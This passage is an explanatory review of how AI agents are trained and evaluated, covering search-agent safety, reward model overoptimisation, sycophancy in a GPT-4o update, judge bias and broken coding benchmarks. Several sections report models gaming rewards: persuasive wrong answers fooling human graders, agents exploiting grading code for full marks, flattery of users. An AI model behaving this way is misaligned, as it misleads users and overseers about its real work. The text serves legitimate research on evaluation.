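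The study's abstract reports this fall as a 68.6% reduction compared with the model before reinforcement learning, but the figures compare the trained model with and without the manipulation. In a smaller test, the original model's queries scored only about 36 under the manipulation, so training accounts for just part of the drop. There is still evidence that training contributed, because query safety under the manipulation fell over 200 training steps as accuracy on ordinary questions rose.

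Yang and colleagues think the reward taught the agent to search for whatever the user had asked, in nearly the same words. The reward also directly favoured searching, since a correct answer earned 1.0 if the attempt followed a format that included a search and 0.8 otherwise. Unlike Zhan and colleagues, they found that GRPO made queries less safe than PPO did. Zhan and colleagues added stabilising terms to their GRPO training, which may partly explain the disagreement.

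#### What the safety reward changed

Zhan and colleagues' remedy, SafeSearch, mixes about 12,000 harmful requests into the training questions and scores them differently. An unsafe answer earns −1.5, while a safe one earns between 1 and 4 depending on how helpful it is. A small extra term rewards safe queries and penalises unsafe ones:

r = 0.5 × (answer score + 0.01 × query score)

A safe query counts +1 and an unsafe one −3.5, with less weight on later queries. A safe answer with a helpfulness score of 3, after one safe search, gets a reward of 0.5 × (3 + 0.01), or about 1.5, where 0.01 is the query term. Removing that term raised harmful answers on the first set from 2.2% to 8.9%, even though it adds only 0.005 to the reward in this example.

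The agent kept its accuracy on ordinary questions. Its safe answers to harmful requests became somewhat more helpful on the first two sets, for example by explaining the law or suggesting a safer alternative. On WildTeaming, however, their average helpfulness fell from 2.88 to 2.16. When Zhan and colleagues removed the reward for helpfulness, harmful answers stayed rare, but the safe answers became much less helpful on all three sets.

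SafeSearch worked less well on the smaller model, where harmful answers on WildTeaming fell only from 88.6% to 48.9%. The WildTeaming results are also the least independent of the training data, because the harmful training requests came from the same collection. GPT-OSS-20B judged safety during training and also graded the final test, so any systematic errors in its judgements would affect both.

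The Oxford-led team used a different remedy. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with harmful queries and penalised it during training on harmless questions. Under the manipulation, this restored query safety to its level before reinforcement learning, with little loss of accuracy. But that level was low, at about 40 out of 100 for Qwen. The team also tested the remedy only against the manipulation they had used to find the problem.

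### Whether larger models avoid the problem

Most of these experiments used open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and a defender of current training could reasonably doubt that the results apply to leading systems. The Oxford-led study offers some evidence at 32 billion parameters, where the manipulation cut query safety from 51.0 to 31.5. Yin and colleagues also ran their missing-tool test on much larger models, comparing standard versions with versions trained for reasoning:

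| Model and parameters | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek, 671 billion | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

The reasoning version failed more often in every pair, but the increases in the largest models were far smaller than the jump from 34.8% to 90.2% in the controlled experiment. With no tool available, Kimi K2's failures rose from about 3 to about 13 of 296 requests. The two versions in each pair may also differ in training data or other respects, so reinforcement learning may not have caused the whole difference.

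Work from 2026 finds poor judgement about tools in larger models too, though not consistently. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, while a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters made 864. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks, only some of which required a tool. Most models did not call tools when they didn't need them. But Llama 3.1 70B tended to call them regardless, and its accuracy on tasks that needed no tool differed by 89 percentage points from that of the similarly sized Qwen2.5 72B. The best of the 19 models used tools cleanly 86.33% of the time.

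Zeng and colleagues also tested commercial models from late 2025 on GSM8K problems that each model usually solved without tools. GPT-5.2 called a tool about once every ten problems, and Gemini 3 Pro nearly once per problem. With tools available, Gemini's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 86.5%. Part of that fall may come from how they chose the problems. Choosing problems that a model had just solved without tools favours its score without them, and accuracy would probably drop somewhat on a second attempt anyway.

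Large models can therefore also misjudge when to use a tool, but the most dramatic failures come from small models. None of these 2026 studies repeats the controlled training experiments on a model as large as the leading ones, so it is uncertain how much reinforcement learning contributes to these failures at that scale.

### Whether a better reward is enough

The case for better rewards is stronger. Penalizing tool calls reduced them by about two thirds in Zeng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model and by about 60% in their 32-billion-parameter one, while average accuracy over three tests changed by no more than roughly a point. SafeSearch shows that training can improve safety without reducing accuracy. These results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning inevitably damages judgement about tools.

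But rewarding agents for making fewer calls can also cause failures. *Learning When Not to Act* warns that strong penalties early in training can teach an agent to avoid tools altogether. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) describes agents that earn extra reward by cutting even calls they need, which makes them less accurate. This is a form of reward hacking, and it would look like an improvement if only the number of calls were measured. Detecting it requires testing agents both on tasks that need the tool and on tasks that don't.

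Developers also have to know about a failure before they can design a reward against it. In the SafeSearch experiments, the agent trained only for usefulness and the agent with the safety reward both answered 54.9% of TriviaQA questions correctly. A developer who saw only that score would not have known that the usefulness-only agent gave harmful answers to about a third of the dangerous requests in the first two test sets, while the agent with the safety reward did so for about 2% or fewer.

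## Learned rewards and faulty graders

In the SafeSearch experiments, one language model judged safety in both training and the final test, so neither could expose that model's mistakes.

### The goal, the reward and the measure

Reports on trained agents often merge three things. The goal is what people want, which for the booking assistant is a suitable appointment that the user has agreed to pay for. The training reward is the number that the learning algorithm raises, such as a reward model's score. The evaluation measure is the number in the report, such as a success rate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, make a similar separation. They distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how it scores with an automatic stand-in for that person. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human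 feedback, a common name for training on people's preferences.)

Suppose people who compare the assistant's closing messages tend to prefer the more confident one. A reward model fitted to their choices will score confident messages higher, and training will make the assistant's messages more confident. If the developer then evaluates the assistant with the same kind of comparison, its score will rise even if its bookings are no better than before. The clinic's own records would show whether the bookings had improved, because they don't depend on how the message sounds.

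### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The logistic formula for preferences given earlier is known as the Bradley–Terry model, after the authors of a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to request x. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the fitting step, which minimises the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

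loss = log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen)))

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, and 1.31 if the scores are swapped, so training the reward model raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Only the difference between the scores affects the loss, so a high score means nothing by itself. The loss also doesn't account for why people preferred an answer. If chosen answers tend to be longer, more confident or more in agreement with the user, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding those features.

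A policy that raises this score can lose quality for two reasons. The first is that selecting for high scores also selects answers whose scores are too high by chance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance, an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of only 1. In this simple case, quality still rises with the score, but more slowly.

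Quality falls only if the reward model is wrong in a more systematic way. Henry points out that developers usually test a reward model before reinforcement learning begins, on comparisons from the same source as its training data. The policy then moves towards answers unlike any in those comparisons. For example, a reward model might correctly learn that a polite message is better than a curt one, but then give ever higher scores to messages so effusive that no user would want them.

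### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured this decline, which they call overoptimisation. Because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

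They used two methods: reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far the policy had moved, they took the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the new policy and the original. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

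best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gold score of 1.25 when d is 2.5 and loses all of that gain by d = 5. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer watching only that score would see steady progress.

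Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy did not overoptimise more than a smaller one. The main limitation is that the gold standard was also a model, so the experiment shows how the scores of two reward models diverge under optimisation. This is only indirect evidence of how a reward model's scores diverge from human judgements.

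Training without a separate reward model does not avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, when GPT-4's judgements are the gold standard for evaluation.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the improvement that M comparisons can support when the policy moves by a KL divergence of K, and checked its form with a 70-billion-parameter gold model:

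achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

Increasing M from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by a factor of only about 1.4. Once K is well above log M, moving the policy further brings no more improvement and risks overoptimisation.

The same pattern appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on rewards from rubrics, written lists of criteria for a good answer. In its medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Between steps 320 and 460, one such model's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972, while a reference rating fell from 803 to 502. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf reward model never reached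 803, but at step 460 it was ahead, at 542. The better reward model therefore produced a better policy only if the developer stopped training in time, and the developer could not tell from that model's ratings when to stop.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Human graders can also be faulty. Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They paid people to judge the outputs, allowing 3 minutes per answer and 10 per program. After preference training, the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. Among outputs that were wrong both before and after training, the share that people accepted rose by 18 points for programs and, with a task-specific reward model, by 24 points for story questions.

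This result became well known as evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* later weakened that evidence considerably. It found that the training code had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories. When a policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't check it, the policy can earn more reward only by sounding persuasive.

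The critics fixed these faults in one of the three experiments and also switched to a newer model that reasons before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but restored the truncation, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, whose instructions were also cut off in about a third of cases.

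The 2024 experiment is therefore good evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing when neither the model nor the judge has the facts, but it is little help in estimating how often this happens in a well-built training process. The critics accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

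### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented product failure of this kind is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

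OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that results generally looked good on the company's standard tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its safety tests concentrated on direct harms by malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. The company released the new version because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

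The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated the cause.

The user trial also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a trial that counts those ratings, so the trial was a poor check on this reward. The testers' unease didn't depend on user ratings, which made it more informative than its vagueness suggested. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the metrics are good.

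### When similar models train and grade the agent

Many developers now use a language model as the judge in both training and evaluation. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how far such a judge's scores can diverge from true accuracy. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct solutions, and was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy measured against the correct solutions stayed at about 20%.

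A short formula gives the size of the error. If a is the true accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects, then

judge's pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

The pass rate can therefore exceed the true accuracy, a, by at most 1 − a. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's written reasoning, which left many wrong answers that the judge could accept. When a model reasoned normally and was right about 84% of the time, the gap was under 9 points. A gap as large as 74 points is thus a risk only on tasks that agents mostly fail.

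Switching to a different judge for the final test gave limited protection. After training, a Llama judge accepted 57% of the wrong answers, up from 48%, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. A panel that passed an answer only when judges from all three model families agreed still accepted 55% of the wrong ones. Making the judge commit to its own solution before using the answer being graded cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. This remedy depends on a judge that can usually solve the problem, so it offers less protection on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

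A model can also learn a much narrower fault from its judge. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the Llama model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had previously known, on questions it had never trained on, but it still named almost all present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused, so it had not forgotten the capitals.

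The usual statistics did not show the loss. Yue and Vance compared models trained by judges with models that refused equally often but were trained by a grader that rejected answers at random. The two groups refused nearly the same number of questions they could have answered correctly, 25.5 and 26.6 per 100 new questions, but the judge-trained models concentrated their refusals in certain categories. A majority vote of five judges did almost as much damage as a single judge, removing 85% and 95% of the category in the two models, because the judges shared the same doubt.

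Isolated mistakes by a judge did much less harm. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was only 3 points. An occasional wrong verdict mostly affects the question concerned, whereas a consistent bias against a kind of question also affects other questions. Developers should therefore check a judge's error rate on each kind of question as well as its overall accuracy.

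### Whether reward-model benchmarks predict the trained policy

Developers could avoid some of these problems if a quick test identified good reward models before training. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 for this purpose. In most of its 1,865 items, a reward model scores four answers, one of which is right, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

The benchmark works well for best-of-n sampling but less well for reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers that those models picked out of 16. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. They found that a very low score was a warning sign of a poor policy, but that suitable reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models did not improve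 the policy at all, mostly because they were built on a different base model from the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for strong training.

A reward model's benchmark scores can be a poor guide to how well a policy trained with it will perform. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than a point. Rewards rose steadily during training with both, but one of the resulting policies collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 tended to improve the policy less. Accuracy on prompts similar to those used in training was a better predictor of improvement.

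*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests why an accurate judge can still be a poor source of reward. An 8-billion-parameter judge was accurate on a fixed set of test answers, but during training it gave nearly the same high reward to every answer in a group. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so it had little to learn from. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge preserved more of these differences and produced the best policy in the comparison, although the researchers inspected only eight groups of four answers.

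Better benchmarks may narrow this gap. For judgements that depend on an individual user's preferences, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores match the performance of trained policies much more closely than other benchmarks' scores do. For now, benchmark scores can rule out the worst reward models, but choosing among the rest requires training a policy with each and testing that policy by some measure other than the reward.

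### Errors in the graders of agent tasks

Agent benchmarks often replace the learned judge with a program, but people write the program and its answer key, and both can be wrong. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' accuracy was consistently higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. Some of that rise may come from dropping tasks that were harder anyway, but some correct agents fail because the key is wrong. The agents' stated confidence also matched their results better on the sound tasks, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

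#### Two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves a problem if its code change passes tests it cannot see. Three experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

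OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500-problem benchmark. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit focused on problems that were likely to be faulty. Many of the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working solutions. If all 82 problems were impossible, no agent could honestly score above about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

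Other errors favoured the agents. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions, which shows that it had been trained on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The benchmark therefore understated some agents' ability by rejecting good work and overstated it by testing what they had memorised, and readers can't detect either effect from the final percentage.

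OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least about a tenth of the benchmark.

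#### Full marks without doing the tasks

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by doctoral student Hao Wang, examined whether an agent could get a high score by exploiting the evaluation software. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that their agent scored 100% on five well-known agent benchmarks and roughly 100% on a sixth without solving any tasks.

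Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, whether in training or in a test. The Berkeley team's result shows that a score near 100% is not, by itself, evidence that an agent did the work. It does not show that the published scores on those benchmarks are false, because the team built its agent to look for such weaknesses. Other agents have exploited graders without being built to do so. Buntz cites findings by the evaluation group METR that models from 2025 exploited the grader in every attempt at certain research tasks where they could see the scoring function.

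#### What grader errors do to a score

Zhou's formula also applies to task graders. Suppose the booking assistant's measured success rate of 65% comes from a grader that rejects 20% of good attempts and accepts 10% of bad ones. The assistant's true success rate is about 79%. If the grader instead rejects 5% of good attempts and accepts 30% of bad ones, the true rate is about 54%. To estimate the grader's error rates, the developer would have to check a sample of passes and failures by hand.

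Success rates from a faulty grader still rank agents fairly if the grader makes the same errors with all of them. With the first set of error rates, a true difference of 10 points between two assistants would appear as 7, and the better one would still come first.

The argument fails when training changes the error rates. If training against this grader teaches the assistant to produce bad attempts that look good, the grader might accept 30% of bad attempts instead of 10%. The score would then rise from 65% to about 69% even though the bookings had not improved. This change can be large, as in Zhou's experiment, where the judge went from accepting 65% of wrong answers to accepting 91%. Comparing two training methods is therefore safest when the final test's grader was not used to train either agent and does not share the training judge's errors.

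### Whether checkable rewards remove the problem

Henry argues that where a program can verify the result, replacing the reward model with that program eliminates reward hacking "by construction". This is a strong argument, because the policy no longer has a learned model of people's preferences to exploit. It is supported by Zhou's control experiment, which used the same algorithm and data but based the reward on an exact match with the true solution. The judge's scores did not inflate, and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

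However, a grading program checks only what it was written to check. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward was fully checkable, because a program earned it by passing the two simplest tests for each problem. People approved of more programs after training, but the number that passed all the tests hardly changed. The cut-off instructions may have contributed, but even without them, a policy can pass two easy tests without solving the problem. The low-coverage tests in SWE-Bench Pro would be faulty rewards for the same reason. Matching a correct number exactly is much harder to do without solving the problem than passing a short list of tests or a comparison of database records.

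Reward hacking in checkable environments may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, summarise a 2025 Anthropic result in which models that learned to hack rewards in the company's own training environments became misaligned more broadly. They acknowledge that misalignment rates in their own experiments were low and the error bars fairly wide, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

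Many tasks also have no exact check. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent interactions as examples, because several outcomes can be acceptable. They warn that rewards become easier to exploit and more prone to shared errors as they rely less on independent evidence. A program can confirm that the booking assistant reserved Wednesday at 14:00, but it can less easily check whether the assistant explained the cancellation terms clearly. Checkable rewards remove a major source of error where they apply, but the rest of the work still needs a judge.

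### Narrow measures and invalid ones

A narrow measure can be valid. For example, the success rate on one simulated clinic's site is valid if the grader judges every booking correctly. Developers can address the narrowness by adding tests of other sites or of safety. A measure is invalid if it fails to capture even what it is meant to, such as when a wrong answer key causes the grader to reject a correct booking. The developer then has to repair the grader.

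The same score can be valid but narrow, or invalid, depending on the claim it is used to support. The assistant that paid without asking still made the booking, so its pass is valid but narrow evidence that the agent completes errands. The pass is invalid as evidence that the agent follows its instructions, because the grader never checked whether it asked before paying.

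## Repeated runs and long tasks

Even when the grader is reliable, a pass shows only that the agent succeeded once. The booking assistant may reserve the right slot today and fail the same task tomorrow, because its model picks words partly at random and small differences in timing or hardware can change the output. A single success rate also combines short tasks with long ones, which give the agent more chances to make a mistake.

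### Several attempts at the same task

Write pₜ for the chance that an agent passes task t on one attempt. The success rate estimates the average of pₜ over all tasks. If separate attempts at a task are independent, the measures for k attempts are

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − pₜ)ᵏ

pass^k = average over tasks of pₜᵏ

Pass@k and pass^k both equal the success rate when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test ten candidate fixes and keep one that works. The booking assistant gets one try at each payment, and its users want every try to work, so pass^k is the better guide.

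The average comes after the power, so agents with the same success rate can differ widely. Suppose a repeatable agent always solves the same 80% of tasks, while an erratic agent solves every task 80% of the time:

| | Repeatable agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@3 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| pass^3 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Outcome consistency, a measure from Rabanser and colleagues, is the average of (2pₜ − 1)² across tasks, where pₜ is the agent's success rate on task t. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. If an agent always fails the same fifth of tasks, a developer can identify those tasks and send them to a person. This is not possible when the failures change unpredictably from run to run. But an agent that fails every task also has perfect consistency,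 so the measure is useful only alongside a success rate.

Small numbers of runs distort these figures. If an agent passes a task in four of five runs, cubing 0.8 gives 0.51, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average. A fairer estimate is the fraction of three-run groups in which all three runs passed. Four of the ten possible groups qualify, which gives 0.40. Outcome consistency has the same upward bias. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36.

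An earlier version of the formula erred in the other direction. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, that version scored every task with mixed results as 0, whether the agent passed two of five runs or four. Readers noticed the mistake, and the final paper corrects it.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, then defined twelve measures for agents. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

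| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2pₜ − 1)² |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| Consistency | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
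| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio after rewording the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
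| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity among tasks with a broken rule |

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after a check for grading errors.

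Every agent ran each task five times, with temperature set to zero where the model allowed it. For the robustness tests, GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each request, and the test software made tools fail with 20% probability. The software also changed details such as field names and date formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the full record of the attempt and judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious its errors were.

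The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a high average.

### How far reliability has improved

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months between the oldest and newest models, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. This may be because agents choose from a small set of actions on τ-bench but work on the open web in GAIA.

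Two measures clearly improved in newer models. Their stated confidence matched their success rates better, and the newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Agents also handled tool failures well. Rewording the request hurt performance more, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead to an entirely different search. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

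Princeton University's leaderboard shows how much an accuracy figure can leave out. Three agents with accuracies between 49.9% and 52.8% had outcome consistencies of 0.55, 0.67 and 0.73. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scored only 0.54 for discrimination, where 0.5 is chance, so its stated confidence would have been almost no help to a user deciding which answers to double-check.

The main comparison between accuracy and overall reliability is harder to interpret. Robustness, which makes up a third of the reliability score, was already between 0.84 and 0.99 for all 15 agents, so it had little room to rise. The Brier score, by contrast, partly measures accuracy, so it can rise simply because accuracy does. For example, an agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy.

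Consistency supports the paper's main claim more cleanly than the combined score does. On the leaderboard, the five least accurate agents average 33% accuracy and 0.73 consistency, while the five most accurate average 77% and 0.79. The second group is more than twice as accurate but only slightly more consistent.

Rabanser and colleagues list several limits. They used two benchmarks with one harness for each, and another harness might give a different profile. They used a language model to judge safety, and it makes errors of its own. Setting randomness to zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. With only 26 tasks in τ-bench, each task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. The team also found three ways for agents to reach GAIA's answers during the test, including websites that host them, and blocked all three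 before producing the final results.

### Whether greater capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers cannot count on reliability to follow from higher accuracy, except at the limit where an agent always succeeds. Such an agent is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence. But current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

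If an agent's average success rate is a, its pass^k must lie between aᵏ and a. At an average of 80%, pass^5 could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.80, so the average gives only a rough idea of it. At 99%, pass^5 must be between 0.95 and 0.99, and repeated runs would add little.

The objection is therefore right about jobs that an agent almost always completes. The reply about harder benchmarks is weaker here, since a company may use an agent for one fixed job and never give it anything harder. But a 99% success rate with one wording of a request does not guarantee success with another wording, or when the payment tool is down, so those conditions need their own tests.

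Consistency is not always desirable. Someone who asks for ideas five times probably wants five different answers, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest dropping or reweighting measures that conflict with the agent's purpose. How much consistency an agent needs also depends on supervision. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful to a person who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

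### Why errors do not simply multiply

Longer tasks are harder partly because they contain more steps. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of success is then p multiplied by itself n times:

P(success) = pⁿ

If an agent completes each step with an independent probability of p, its chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ. With p = 0.99, that chance is 0.37 for 100 steps and 0.04 for 318 steps, the average number of tool calls Claude Opus 4.7 made per task in OSWorld 2.0. By this formula, even an agent that completes 99% of individual steps would fail most tasks of that length.

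Real agents can correct their mistakes, so their success rates depart from the formula. If an agent corrects a share r of its errors, the chance that a step leaves an uncorrected error falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, the chance of success over 100 steps rises from 0.37 to 0.90.

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded such repairs in AI research tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours, in which agents repeatedly revise a program and measure each version. GPT-5.5 made about ten scored revisions per run, and its score dropped after about 13% of them. If a single drop had been enough to ruin a run, about three quarters of its runs would have failed. Instead, its final versions kept 96% of the best score reached during the run. Agents in these tasks can go back to a saved version, but the booking assistant cannot take back a payment so easily.

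Steps are not independent either. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and completes each step of the other half 98% of the time. Its average success rate per step is 99%, but its probability of completing 100 steps without an error is (1 + 0.13) / 2, or about 0.57. When errors cluster in particular tasks, more of the other tasks finish without any.

Dependence can also make things worse, because an early mistake can lead to later ones. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023, which became argumentative or declared affection for users in long conversations until Microsoft limited their length. Li and colleagues tested dependence by erasing an agent's notes and memory midway through a run while keeping its current program. For six of the seven models, the next version of the program was worse on average than when the agent kept its notes.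 In fewer cases, the notes did harm by preserving a false conclusion or tying the agent to a mediocre approach.

Evaluations should therefore measure how quickly errors accumulate. Rabanser and colleagues leave this as an open question and do not test it.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures agents' success at different task lengths, defining length as the time a skilled person needs rather than the number of steps. Agents usually take much less time than that. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing.

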